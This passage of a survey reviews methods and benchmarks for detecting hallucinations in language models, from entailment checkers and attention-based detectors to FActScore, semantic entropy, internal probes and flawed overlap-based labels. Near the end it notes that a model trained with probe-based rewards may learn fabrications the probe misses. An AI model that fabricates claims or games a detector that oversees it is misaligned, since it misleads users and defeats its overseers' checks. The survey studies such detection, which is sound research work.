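Another approach uses programs built for other purposes, such as entailment checkers, which translation researchers had tried in 2008. These can test whether a summary follows from its source document. Maynez and colleagues trained one on ordinary sentence pairs. Its scores correlated with human judgments of faithfulness at 0.431, compared with at most 0.197 for ROUGE, which counts words shared with a reference summary.

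In a question-answering check, one program writes questions that the summary answers, another answers them from the source document, and a third compares the answers. The check's correlation in the same study was only 0.044, although it seems closer to how a person would check facts. One summary said a coal mine had collapsed "as a result of the loss of a coal mine", and it passed because the question was what type of mine had collapsed. "The authority rejected Ms Weber's application" could pass in the same way. If the question is whose application the authority rejected, a program reading the letter may well answer "Ms Weber's", which matches the summary.

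FRANK's results were less favourable to entailment. Pagnoni and colleagues compared several checkers on XSum and on CNN/DM, a collection of news stories with longer summaries. FactCC and DAE test entailment, QAGS and FEQA use questions, and BERTScore, as used here, compares word meanings in the summary and the article.

| Checker | Correlation with human judgments, CNN/DM | Correlation, XSum |
|---|---|---|
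| FactCC | 0.36 | 0.07 |
| DAE | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| QAGS | 0.13 | −0.02 |
| FEQA | −0.01 | 0.02 |
| BERTScore (precision) | 0.35 | 0.18 |

These figures exclude differences between whole systems and between collections. Those differences accounted for much of FEQA's apparent agreement with human judgments when scores were pooled. Pooling had misled translation researchers in much the same way. The XSum figures are low partly because 92% of the XSum summaries contained an error, which left few error-free summaries for comparison. Even so, FactCC and DAE reached rank correlations of 0.25 and 0.28 on XSum.

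FactCC's developers trained it on artificial errors. It worked better on summaries from older models than on those from pre-trained models, whose errors may be harder to imitate. It could also barely detect coreference and discourse errors.

An entailment checker can't measure whether a summary is good. Any document entails its own first sentence, so copying that sentence gets a high score. Maynez and colleagues therefore advised combining entailment with a comparison against a reference summary. When they used entailment to choose among the four systems' summaries, the share of faithful summaries rose to 31.5%, from 26.9% for the best single system.

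### Whether the model used the text

Detectors can also look inside the model, as those based on source contributions do in translation. A language model reads the supplied text and its own earlier words as one sequence, and each of its attention heads spreads its weight over both. Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, calculated for every head

lookback ratio = A_context / (A_context + A_new)

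where A_context is the average attention per token of supplied text and A_new is the average per token that the model has written so far. If a head gives 60% of its attention to a 300-token letter and 40% to 20 tokens of its own summary, the averages are 0.002 and 0.02, and the ratio is 0.09. A simple classifier then learns which heads' ratios go with hallucinations. The model in the study, Llama 2 7B, has 1,024 heads.

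Chuang and colleagues used GPT-4o to label hallucinations in Llama's summaries and answers. Their classifier, Lookback Lens, had an AUROC of 85 when trained on answers and tested on summaries, and 82 when trained on summaries and tested on answers. But those tests used text already divided into faithful and hallucinated passages, a division that isn't available in practice. When the classifier used a sliding window of eight tokens instead, both figures fell to 66. A rival classifier that used the model's internal states scored higher than Lookback Lens on the task it was trained on (about 95 to 97, against 85 to 87), but only 56 to 59 on the other task.

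Xu and colleagues had found that in translation, the pattern of the source's contributions was more informative about faithfulness than their total. Lookback Lens can partly capture such patterns because it can give each attention head a different weight. But attention to the source doesn't prove that the model used it, since a model may attend to "did not reject" and write "rejected".

Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, tried to measure use more directly, with two scores for each generated token:

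- The context score takes the tenth of the supplied tokens that a head attends to most and measures how similar their internal representation is to that of the new token.
- The knowledge score compares the model's predictions before and after each feed-forward layer, where models are thought to store facts. A large change suggests that the model is adding something from memory.

The detector adds up the knowledge scores of certain layers and subtracts the context scores of certain heads, with weights fitted to labelled data. Llama's hallucinated responses had higher knowledge scores in later layers and lower context scores in 1,006 of the 1,024 heads. Sun and colleagues found that the model more often attended to information and then lost it than failed to attend to it.

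On RAGTruth, the better of ReDeEP's two versions had these AUROC scores, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Detector | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| Best existing detector in the comparison | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| ReDeEP | 0.75 | 0.75 |

ReDeEP's lead is small. The first row is more surprising: perplexity was close to guessing here, although it carries the same information as the average log-probability that detected hallucinated translations so well in HalOmi. Unlike a translation system that has stopped using the source, a language model can assign high probability to a detail from memory that the passages don't support, and one such detail barely changes the average over a response of more than a hundred words.

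Both detectors need access to the model's internal calculations, which companies usually don't provide for commercial models.

### Detectors that read the source and the response

RAGTruth contains 17,790 responses from six 2023 models, covering answers to everyday questions, news summaries, and descriptions of restaurants and bars written from structured data. Annotators found a hallucination in 43% of the responses. The rate was 69% for the descriptions and around 30% for the other tasks, partly because models often treated empty data fields as "no".

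Niu and colleagues compared GPT-4 Turbo, working from a prompt, with a small Llama 2 model that they trained on RAGTruth's annotations.

| Detector and task | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, whole responses | 46.9 | 97.9 | 63.4 |
| Trained Llama 2 13B, whole responses | 76.9 | 80.7 | 78.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, marked spans | 18.4 | 60.9 | 28.3 |
| Trained Llama 2 13B, marked spans | 55.6 | 50.2 | 52.7 |

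GPT-4 Turbo caught nearly every faulty response, but only because it flagged far too many responses overall. On the business descriptions, it had a recall of 100% and a precision of 64%, about what it would get by flagging everything. Training helped far more here than it did for translation errors in 2025, but the prompted model was also much weaker than those of 2025. The trained detector was already useful for choosing between two responses. With pairs of responses from Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, choosing the one with fewer detected hallucinations reduced the hallucination rate from 52% to 41%.

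In *LLMs as Span Annotators*, Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) used one method for several tasks, including translation. They gave six language models the human annotators' guidelines and had them list each error with a reason, the exact words and a category. For translation, the prompt named MQM's accuracy errors as a hint, but the models labelled each error only as major or minor. For weather forecasts, phone descriptions and football reports written from data, the categories included "contradictory" and "not checkable", which correspond to mistranslation and addition. A third, "misleading", covered true statements that leave out something important. This is the closest any of these schemes comes to a category for omission, and annotators can mark it because the misleading statement is in the text.

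| Task | Best model | F1, category must match | F1, any category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts written from data | o3-mini | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| Translation into nine languages | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| Propaganda techniques in news | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 0.14 | 0.34 |

On the texts written from data, the best models agreed with crowd workers about as well as the workers agreed with one another, at $3.60 per thousand texts instead of $500. But agreement with the workers is a weak standard, because their marks were often not fully correct, even though they had passed a qualifying test that most candidates failed. When the researchers checked samples of 108 marks, they judged 49 of the workers' marks fully correct and 52 of the models'. For translation, WMT's annotators had marked nothing in 66% of the outputs, so some of the models' apparent false alarms were probably real errors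 that the annotators had missed, as in the later Russian study.

Detailed guidelines helped both models that Kasner and colleagues tried them on. Five worked examples raised one model's F1 from 0.20 to 0.25 but lowered the other's from 0.25 to 0.21. For omissions, they recommended combining span marking with other methods.

### Newer models and harder tests

As models improved, researchers needed harder cases. Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) built *FaithBench* from summaries by ten models from eight families, keeping only those on which popular detectors disagreed. Human experts then labelled the summaries. Even the best detectors were right only about half the time, partly because the selection ensured that at least one detector was wrong about every summary.

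A year later, *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) reported much better results on the same dataset, which covers only 75 articles. With a prompting method called FaithJudge, OpenAI's o3-mini reached a balanced accuracy of 84.0% and GPT-4o reached 79.5%. Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on faithful and unfaithful summaries, so guessing scores 50%. GPT-4o had been one of the judges whose disagreements defined the original test, so the method seems to have mattered at least as much as the newer model.

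Research on detectors for retrieval-based answers has been slower to replace its old test data. *LUMINA* (2025), which like ReDeEP combines signals of context and knowledge, used RAGTruth. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) and *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) did too, though the latter also used questions on Wikipedia articles and car manuals. In RAGTruth's question-answering part, 51.2% of Llama 2 7B's answers contain a hallucination, compared with 4.4% of GPT-4's. The two OpenAI models wrote only about 7% of the faulty answers, so a high score there mostly reflects how well a detector catches mistakes by small models from 2023.

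Google's FACTS Grounding, introduced in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025), measures the models themselves by testing their long responses based on a document in the prompt. According to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), the first version had 1,719 tasks in fields such as medicine, law and finance, with inputs of up to 32,000 tokens. Three language models judged each response twice, first for eligibility and then for grounding. The eligibility check partly addresses the problem of omissions, because without it a model could score well with a short, safe reply that ignored the request. Gemini 2.0 Flash led the first ranking with 83.6%.

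Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, replaced the judges, so their December 2025 scores are not comparable with earlier ones. They also tested how well models answer factual questions from memory.

| Model | Grounded in the document | Correct from memory |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 76.4% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1% | 30.6% |
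| GPT-5.1 | 50.0% | 43.2% |
| o3 | 36.2% | 57.1% |

These figures date from late 2025, and developers have released stronger models since. They count whole responses, so a long answer can fail because of one unsupported claim. The benchmark's makers also built the model in first place. Even so, the two columns differ too much to measure one ability. Gemini 3 Pro scored far higher than its predecessor on answering from memory but lower on grounding, and o3 answered more questions from memory than GPT-5 but had barely half its grounding score. A model with more stored knowledge also has more it can add that the document doesn't support.

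## Fabrication in answers without a source, 2023 to 2026

A fabrication is a false or invented statement in an answer that had no source. For example, when a user asks a model for a biography of Mary I of England without giving it a text to follow, the model writes from what it learned in training and may invent a date or a marriage.

Most of the methods developed for translation don't work on answers without a source. An MQM annotator finds errors by comparing an output with its source, and without one would have to research each statement. Quality estimation metrics such as CometKiwi need the source as an input, so they cannot run. A detector that measures how much the source contributed to an output could only measure the contribution of the question, which doesn't contain the answer.

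Omission also has no clear meaning without a source text. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a short biography of Mary I that is accurate but explains only how she lost her place in the line of succession, not how she got it back. Many readers would call that a serious gap, but there is no source to determine what a short biography has to include.

Without a source to check against, researchers have mainly either looked up evidence for each statement or looked for signs of model uncertainty about the answer.

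### Checking each claim

Min and colleagues found that 40% of the sentences in ChatGPT's biographies mixed supported and unsupported information, so judging whole sentences would be too crude. Their method, FActScore, works on smaller units:

1. Split the answer into short claims, each with one piece of information.
2. Look for evidence on each claim in a trusted collection of texts, in this case Wikipedia.
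3. Decide whether the evidence supports the claim.
4. Calculate the share of claims that it supports.

FActScore of an answer = supported claims / all claims

A model's score is the average over the questions it answers. Suppose a model writes a biography of an invented architect, Ada Lind, and the evaluator splits it into ten claims:

| Claims in the biography | What the encyclopedia has | Supported claims |
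|---|---|---|
| Her profession, birthplace, birth year and university, and the names of three of her buildings | The same details | 7 of 7 |
| Her concert hall opened in 1970 | It opened in 1980 | 0 of 1 |
| She had two children | No mention | 0 of 1 |
| A court convicted her of fraud | No mention | 0 of 1 |

The score is 7/10, or 70%. It counts a wrong year, a detail that may well be true and a libellous invention as equally bad, whereas MQM would grade them by severity. Leaving out the building that made Lind famous would not change the score. A model that wrote only her profession, birthplace and birth year would score 100%, and one that declined to write about her would not be penalised. Min and colleagues therefore advise publishing the score with the share of refusals and the average number of claims.

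SAFE, a claim checker from 2024, came with a measure that also rewards answers for containing enough information. *HalluLens* (2025) explains that this measure, F1@K, bases recall on the length that people prefer. If S is the number of supported claims and K is the number a reader would want,

recall = S/K, or 1 if S is larger than K

F1@K combines this recall with precision, the share of claims that are supported, in the usual F1 formula.

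With K at 14, the ten-claim biography of Lind has a recall of 0.50 and an F1 of 0.58. The three-claim version has perfect precision but a recall of 0.21, so its F1 is 0.35. Including recall stops very short answers from scoring highest, but K is only a number of claims, so seven trivial claims count as much as seven important ones. *Beyond Precision* (2026) proposes a form of recall that accounts for the importance of facts. This is closer to what a translator means by omission, although someone still has to decide which facts are important.

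### How well claim checking works

Min and colleagues first paid freelancers about $4 per biography to do the checking by hand. For 183 people with Wikipedia pages, InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, 71.5%. Current models are much better than these early ones, but the pattern of errors may persist. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% to 16% as the people became more obscure, and all three models made more errors towards the end of a biography than at the start.

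Unsupported claims aren't always false. The researchers examined 30 of PerplexityAI's unsupported claims and found that a sentence in Wikipedia directly contradicted 13. Another seven were absent from pages that would probably have mentioned them if they were true, and three were annotators' mistakes. PerplexityAI's unsupported sentences had citations about as often as its supported ones (37.6% and 36.0%), so the citations didn't help tell them apart.

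To avoid the cost of human checking, the researchers had a language model judge each claim against retrieved passages. The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between the overall scores from several automatic checkers and the human scores. The "second test" estimates how likely each word of the claim is, given Wikipedia's text.

| Checker | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
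| Random labels | 7.5 | 8.3 | 21.5 |
| Llama with retrieved passages | 14.1 | 17.1 | 0.1 |
| The same, with a second test | 1.4 | 0.4 | 9.9 |
| ChatGPT with retrieved passages | 5.1 | 6.8 | 0.8 |

The paper reports an error below 2 points, but no single checker achieved this for all three models, and someone evaluating a new model would not know which checker to choose. Wrong verdicts in both directions also cancel out in an average, so random labels came closer to the human average for InstructGPT and ChatGPT than the Llama checker with retrieval did. As a checker, ChatGPT was the better judge of individual claims, but it mostly erred by accepting unsupported ones, which inflated its averages. Translation researchers had met the same problem with metrics whose errors cancel out in a system's average score.

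SAFE checks each claim with web searches instead of Wikipedia. *ElementCheck* (2026) describes several later designs, including VeriScore, which extracts only claims that evidence could confirm or refute, and FaStFact, which extracts claims from larger chunks of text and skips the search when its confidence in the verdict is already high. Skipping searches saves money, but the checker then relies on what a model learned in training, as the answer it is checking does.

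Splitting the text into claims seems easier than finding evidence for them. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers checked 410 claims that a language model had extracted from 15 answers. All but one matched the original answer, and the model had missed only three claims. Thirteen could not be understood alone, for example because they contained "he" or "she" instead of a name. A search for evidence can miss the right page or return an unreliable one. Finding evidence is also slow, because a single sentence can produce dozens of claims, each needing several searches.

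### Asking the model again

If a model has learned a fact well, it should give the same answer each time. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, used this idea to look for fabrications without any outside evidence. They had GPT-3 write 238 encyclopedia-style passages, mostly about people, and then generated 20 more versions of each with some randomness in the choice of words. In the most accurate of their five variants, a language model reads each sentence of the original passage and decides whether each new version supports it:

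inconsistency = (versions that do not support the sentence) / (all versions)

If the model's answer is unclear, that version counts as half. The other variants compare word meanings, test for contradiction, use multiple-choice questions or count how often the original's words occur in the new versions.

Annotators checked all 1,908 sentences and found errors in 73% of them. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.75 on whether a sentence contained an error and 0.60 when they also had to distinguish minor errors from major ones. The middle column of the table gives the area under the precision-recall curve for detecting false sentences, which averages a detector's precision as it catches more of them. The last column gives the correlation between each detector's scores and human scores for whole passages.

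| Method | False sentences | Whole passages |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 73.0 | – |
| GPT-3's average log-probability | 83.2 | 0.57 |
| Rarest word among the new versions | 85.6 | 0.65 |
| Contradiction with the new versions | 92.5 | 0.74 |
| Language model reads the new versions | 93.4 | 0.78 |
| Language model reads a Wikipedia paragraph instead | 93.6 | 0.86 |

Even the crude word count detected false sentences better than GPT-3's average log-probability, though scoring each sentence by GPT-3's least likely token did slightly better still (87.5). For ranking passages, one paragraph of real evidence helped more than 20 extra sampled versions, so repeated sampling is mainly useful where such evidence is hard to find.

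The method closely resembles the dropout test in translation, except that Manakul and colleagues left the network intact and varied only its choice of words. Unlike good translations of one sentence, which should all have the same meaning, good biographies of one person can cover different events, so a true but rarely mentioned detail may look like an invention.

### Entropy over meanings

Differences in wording cause a related problem. If a model could equally well write "Canberra", "It's Canberra" or "Australia's capital is Canberra", it has to divide its probability among them. Each answer then looks uncertain, even though nearly all the probability goes to answers that name Canberra. Translation has this problem too, but the source at least determines what has to be said. In a long answer without a source, the order of topics can also vary, so a true sentence about someone's childhood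 may get a low probability only because a sentence about her career was just as likely to come next.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, measured uncertainty about the meaning instead. Entropy is a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is. Their method has three steps:

1. Generate ten answers to the same question.
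2. Put two answers in the same cluster if each implies the other in the context of the question. A language model makes this judgment.
3. Calculate the entropy over the clusters.

With P(Cᵢ) for the probability of cluster i,

semantic entropy = − [ P(C₁) ln P(C₁) + P(C₂) ln P(C₂) + … ]

The full version adds up the model's probabilities for the answers in each cluster. A simpler version, which works about as well, uses the share of the ten answers that fall into it. Suppose a model answers the question about Australia's capital ten times and six answers mean Canberra, three Sydney and one Melbourne. The entropy is

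− (0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90

If no two of the answers have exactly the same wording, an entropy based on wordings is always ln 10, or 2.30, whatever the answers mean:

| Ten differently worded answers | Entropy over wordings | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| All mean Canberra | 2.30 | 0 |
| Six Canberra, three Sydney, one Melbourne | 2.30 | 0.90 |
| Ten different cities | 2.30 | 2.30 |
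| All mean Sydney | 2.30 | 0 |

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on five sets of questions with six open models. Its average AUROC for predicting wrong answers was 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy that ignores meaning and 0.70 for asking the model whether its own answer was true. A classifier trained on the model's internal states also scored 0.69, and did worse when its training questions came from a different set from the test questions.

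Clustering can also go wrong. For a question about when a television service was launched, some answers gave "1998" and others "1 October 1998". The program treated these as different meanings and wrongly flagged the answer as unreliable.

For longer text, the researchers had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people, split the biographies into 150 claims and wrote questions that each claim would answer. They then generated three new answers to each question. This method avoids comparing a sentence about someone's family with one about her career, but it brings back much of the work of claim checking.

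### Consistent mistakes

The last row of the Canberra table shows the main weakness of all these signals. A model that has learned from many inaccurate web pages that Sydney is the capital will give that answer every time, with a high probability and a semantic entropy of zero. Dropout would probably not change the answer either. A claim checker that uses a decent encyclopedia would catch the mistake.

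Farquhar and colleagues aimed to detect only confabulations, their term for wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one attempt to the next. They left out mistakes that a model makes consistently because of its training. They argued from their results that confabulations made up a large share of the errors at the time.

That share may be shrinking. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) observes that models now answer "I don't know" more often. The remaining errors are mostly confident ones, which uncertainty measures are least able to detect. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) combines semantic entropy with token probabilities, partly because a small sample of answers can miss a plausible alternative meaning. It still finds consistently confident hallucinations difficult to identify.

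### Marking fabrications in 14 languages

Readers can't tell from a sentence's score which words to distrust. In Mu-SHROOM, a 2025 shared task, teams had to mark the hallucinated parts of answers from general-purpose models. The task covered 14 languages, according to *SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025). Annotators compared each answer with a Wikipedia page, although the model had answered without a source. They still often disagreed about which words to mark, and agreement varied between languages.

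The task measured overlap in characters:

intersection over union = (characters that both marked) / (characters that either marked)

If the annotators marked "1970" and a program marked "in 1970", the score is 4/7, or 0.57. The organisers also compared a program's confidence about each character with the share of annotators who had marked it, which takes account of disagreement among the annotators. Retrieving evidence helped the competing programs, as it had helped Min's claim checkers.

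The data is much less suitable for testing whether a program can tell good answers from bad ones. *Lowest Span Confidence* (2026) counted 149 hallucinated answers and five clean ones in the English test set, and between three and seven clean ones in the other languages it examined. A program that rejected every English answer would be right 97% of the time. AUROC is also unreliable, because changing the rank of one of the five clean answers can move the result by up to 20 points.

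In 2026 the organisers ran a task that again included a source, this time an image. *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (2026) covers answers about images in English, French, Italian and Chinese. *Sckwoky at SHROOM-Visions* (2026), a competing team's paper, illustrates the labels with a picture of exactly three apples and the answer "There are five apples and a banana". "Five" is a miscounting and "a banana" is an invention. These errors correspond closely to mistranslation and addition in MQM, and an annotator can again find both by comparing the answer with the source.

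### Catching invented names as they appear

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, wanted to warn readers while a model was still writing. They looked for invented entities, such as names, dates and citations, because these have clear boundaries in the text. Their detector is a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal numbers. For token i, with internal state hᵢ,

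probability of fabrication = σ(w · hᵢ + b)

where σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. An entity's score is the highest score of any of its tokens. In a stronger version, the researchers also trained small additions to the model itself, known as LoRA adapters.

The training labels came from Claude 4 Sonnet, which searched the web for each entity. The probe therefore combines the two approaches. It depends on outside evidence during training, but needs only the model's internal state when in use. These are the AUROC scores for Llama 3.3 70B:

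| Detector | Long factual answers | Long medical answers | Short trivia answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| Simple probe | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Probe with adapters | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 |

Perplexity, the equivalent of log-probability in translation, did much worse on long answers than on short ones. One would expect this if long answers leave more room for harmless variation in content and wording.

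A probe trained on one model also worked nearly as well on other models' answers, usually scoring only 0.02 to 0.04 lower, so it must detect something more general than patterns specific to one model. Probes on larger models did better, perhaps because those models encode more of the facts.

The probes are still not accurate enough to rely on. At a setting that wrongly flags 10% of genuine entities, the best one finds about 70% of invented ones. In an answer with 90 genuine entities and 10 invented ones, it would flag nine genuine entities and seven invented ones, so more than half of its flags would be wrong. Obeso and colleagues also tried stopping the model whenever the probe's score rose too high. Reducing fabrications noticeably this way also removed about half of the correct answers.

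The labels have errors too. When the researchers inserted known errors into Wikipedia passages, the labelling method found 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged entities. The researchers labelled the test answers the same way, so the probe may get credit for reproducing some of Claude's mistakes.

Looking for invented entities also misses false relations between real ones. "The authority rejected Ms Weber's application" contains no invented name, yet the rejection may never have happened. The labels sometimes cover longer phrases and so catch a few such errors, but the method was not designed to find them.

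### Probes in 2026

Later studies suggest that results depend heavily on the test data. *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) compares two earlier detectors on six datasets, using the small model Ling-3.0-tiny. DRIFT's AUROC averaged 0.74 and ranged from 0.59 to 0.90, while HaMI's averaged 0.69. DRIFT's best result was on FaithDial, a set of conversations based on supplied facts, so that result is weak evidence about answers from memory. DRIFT scored 0.85 on the GPT-3 passages from the SelfCheckGPT study.

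These scores are for whole answers. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) notes that probes score lower when they have to locate the individual wrong tokens.

It is also unclear how much such detectors respond to what the model has written. *DRIFT* (2026) tested its detector on partial and complete answers to difficult exam questions. AUROC was only 4.9 points higher with the whole answer than with the first 5% of its tokens. Most of the signal was therefore present in that first 5%, so the detector may largely be recognising questions that the model is likely to get wrong. That is useful for deciding when to search for evidence, but it can't show a reader which detail, such as a date, is false.

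Language coverage remains limited. *MultiHaluDet* (2026) reports good results in languages with little training data, but it used test questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash had translated from English, so they may not reflect what speakers of those languages ask. Like other probes, the method also needs access to a model's internal states.

Developers who have that access can also use probes in training. *Features as Rewards* (2026) uses some probes to find invented entities and others to grade the model's attempts to correct or retract them. Supervising a model this way could be much cheaper than searching the web for every claim. But a model rewarded by a probe may learn to produce fabrications that the probe doesn't detect, a risk that translation researchers also found when they trained systems on automatic metrics.

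## Testing hallucination detectors and LLM judges, 2022 to 2026

A hallucination detector's score depends on the labels, texts and models used to test it, as translation researchers found with their own metrics. Only some language model researchers have checked their field's tests for this problem, and when they did, some of the reported progress disappeared.

### One scale for many checkers

By 2022 many programs existed for checking whether a text agreed with its source, but their developers had usually tested each one on a single task. *TRUE* (Honovich, Aharoni and colleagues, 2022) compared 12 of them on 11 existing datasets, which covered summaries, paraphrases, dialogue based on supplied facts, and claims paired with evidence from Wikipedia. In one example, an article said a woman had died aged 92, but the summary said 87.

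The researchers converted all the human labels to yes or no, according to whether everything in the text was consistent with the source. They then measured AUROC on single texts instead of following the usual practice of correlating average scores for whole systems, which doesn't show a developer whether a checker will catch a particular bad summary. AUROC also made very different datasets easier to compare. Only 10.2% of the summaries from Maynez and colleagues' study counted as consistent, against 81.6% in SummEval. A program that rejected everything would be right about 90% of the time on the first and 18% on the second, but its AUROC would be 0.5 on both.

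A yes-or-no scale loses detail. A SummEval summary counted as consistent only if all three experts gave it 5 out of 5, so a summary with a single 4 was in the same class as one that was entirely made up. Honovich and colleagues knew that translation researchers had moved to marking individual errors, but argued that this happened only after years of improvement had made coarse labels insufficient, and that text generation was still at an early stage. That argument was reasonable in 2022, but it weakens as models make fewer and smaller errors.

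Entailment checkers built on large models did well, and so did question-answering checks, which had performed poorly in the earlier studies of summaries. Combining the two worked even better. All the approaches had trouble with long inputs.

Other researchers reused the TRUE benchmark. *TrueTeacher* (2023), for example, compared a new checker with older ones using TRUE's summary datasets and its AUROC measure. But a shared test can go out of date. AggreFact, a benchmark from *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* (2022), combined annotated summaries from earlier studies and grouped them by the age of the system that wrote them. The checkers' ranking changed with the age of the systems, so the best checker for old summaries was not necessarily the best for new ones.

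The errors a summarisation checker is tested on depend on which systems wrote the summaries, just as WMT's tests of metrics depend on which translation systems enter. *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization* (Goyal and Durrett, 2021) had already found that errors differed significantly between datasets, and that the simple artificial errors often used to train checkers did not resemble the real ones in XSum summaries. A checker can therefore improve its average score on a mixed benchmark by getting better at catching mistakes that current models no longer make.

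### Labels from word overlap

Labeling hallucinations has been a problem for answers without a source. Checking thousands of answers by hand is expensive, so researchers have often used ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that an answer and a reference answer share in the same order. The score is the harmonic mean (F1) of that sequence's share of the answer's words and its share of the reference's words. Researchers commonly label an answer a hallucination if it scores below 0.3.

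| Reference | Answer | ROUGE-L | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | Canberra | 1.00 | Correct |
| Canberra | The capital of Australia is Canberra | 0.29 | Hallucination |
| 1 October 1998 | 1 October 1989 | 0.67 | Correct |

If the reference is a single word, a correct answer of n words scores 2/(n + 1), so the rule rejects every correct answer of six words or more.

In *The Illusion of Progress*, Janiak and colleagues (2025) studied how this affects detectors. They had two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, answer about 11,600 questions from three collections. They labelled the answers once with ROUGE-L and once with GPT-4o-mini, which judged whether each answer was correct in meaning.

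To check the labels, three people judged 200 of Mistral's answers. ROUGE-L and GPT-4o-mini each labelled as hallucinations 95.7% of the answers that people considered wrong. But only 40.1% of the answers that ROUGE-L labelled as hallucinations were wrong, compared with 73.6% for GPT-4o-mini. The researchers had chosen the sample to include many answers on which the two methods disagreed, so both would probably do better on ordinary answers. GPT-4o-mini's labels are still a rough substitute for human ones, though they are better than ROUGE-L's.

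The table gives each detector's average AUROC over the three collections. Eigenscore, eRank and LogDet all look for patterns in the model's internal states.

| Detector | Llama, overlap labels | Llama, judge's labels | Mistral, overlap labels | Mistral, judge's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.547 | 0.617 | 0.679 | 0.633 |
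| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| Eigenscore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| eRank | 0.765 | 0.638 | 0.765 | 0.611 |
| LogDet | 0.545 | 0.520 | 0.678 | 0.544 |

Every detector did worse on Mistral's answers with the judge's labels than with the overlap labels. On Llama's answers, three of the six improved at least slightly. The better labels also changed the ranking for Llama, where eRank fell from first to fourth and semantic entropy rose from third to first.

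The largest fall was in perplexity's score on Mistral's answers to the NQ-Open collection, which dropped from 0.852 to 0.584. Janiak and colleagues reported this as a 45.9% fall, but they divided by the lower score. As a share of the original score, the fall is 31%.

In the same study, ROUGE-L separated the answers that GPT-4o-mini labelled right from those it labelled wrong better than BLEU, BERTScore and two checkers designed for summaries did. Part of the problem was therefore the fixed cut-off of 0.3, which does not adjust for how wordy a model is. When the models were first given five example answers, their answers looked more like the references and the gap between the two sets of labels mostly narrowed.

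### Answer length as a sentinel

The overlap rule labeled almost any long answer a hallucination, because answers of more than 100 tokens consistently scored below 0.3, whether they were right or wrong. A detector that responded to length would therefore appear to be good at finding hallucinations. Eigenscore's correlation with answer length was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral, and eRank's was 0.76 and 0.80. Both detectors also lost much of their apparent accuracy when the labels changed. Semantic entropy lost less, and its correlations with length were lower, at 0.44 and 0.63.

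Janiak and colleagues confirmed the effect by repeating sentences in Mistral's answers. Repetition adds no facts, but with four repetitions the AUROC on NQ-Open rose from 0.852 to 0.964.

They then tried length as a detector in its own right, using the judge's labels and the prompts with five examples:

| Detector | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.784 | 0.635 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.773 | 0.732 |
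| Eigenscore | 0.747 | 0.694 |
| eRank | 0.678 | 0.697 |
| Length of one answer | 0.671 | 0.693 |
| Average length of several answers | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Variation in length between answers | 0.751 | 0.610 |

Length serves the same purpose as WMT's sentinel metrics, which show how well a program can score without information it would need to judge a translation. "Canberra" and "Sydney" are one word each, so a program that only counts words can't tell which is the capital. Its score shows how well a detector can do on this test without looking at what the answer says. Eigenscore beat average length by 0.026 for Llama and lost to it by 0.019 for Mistral, which is little evidence that it detects anything about the facts.

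Semantic entropy beat every length measure on average, though by only about 0.02 for each model. The researchers' claim that length can match or exceed it holds for some collections but not for the averages. Length would also be hard to adopt as a detector, because a developer would not know in advance which measure to use. Variation in length was the best of the three for Llama but the worst detector in the whole table for Mistral.

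Some of length's success as a detector is legitimate, because these models' wrong answers did tend to be longer. But the labels may also have contributed, because they counted refusals as hallucinations even though a model that declines to answer has fabricated nothing. If a model's refusals have a typical length, a word count will pick them out.

### Judges that rank models better than answers

Since the better labels came from a language model acting as a judge, the judges need testing too. WMT did this in 2025 with a new task that went beyond translation. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Multilingual Instruction Shared Task*, had people rate two kinds of output from 1 to 7:

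- Answers to open questions, such as a request for a news article about a new shopping centre. Raters scored how well each answer followed the instructions, how natural it sounded and how coherent it was.
- Summaries of customer reviews written in several languages. Raters scored faithfulness, coverage, naturalness and coherence.

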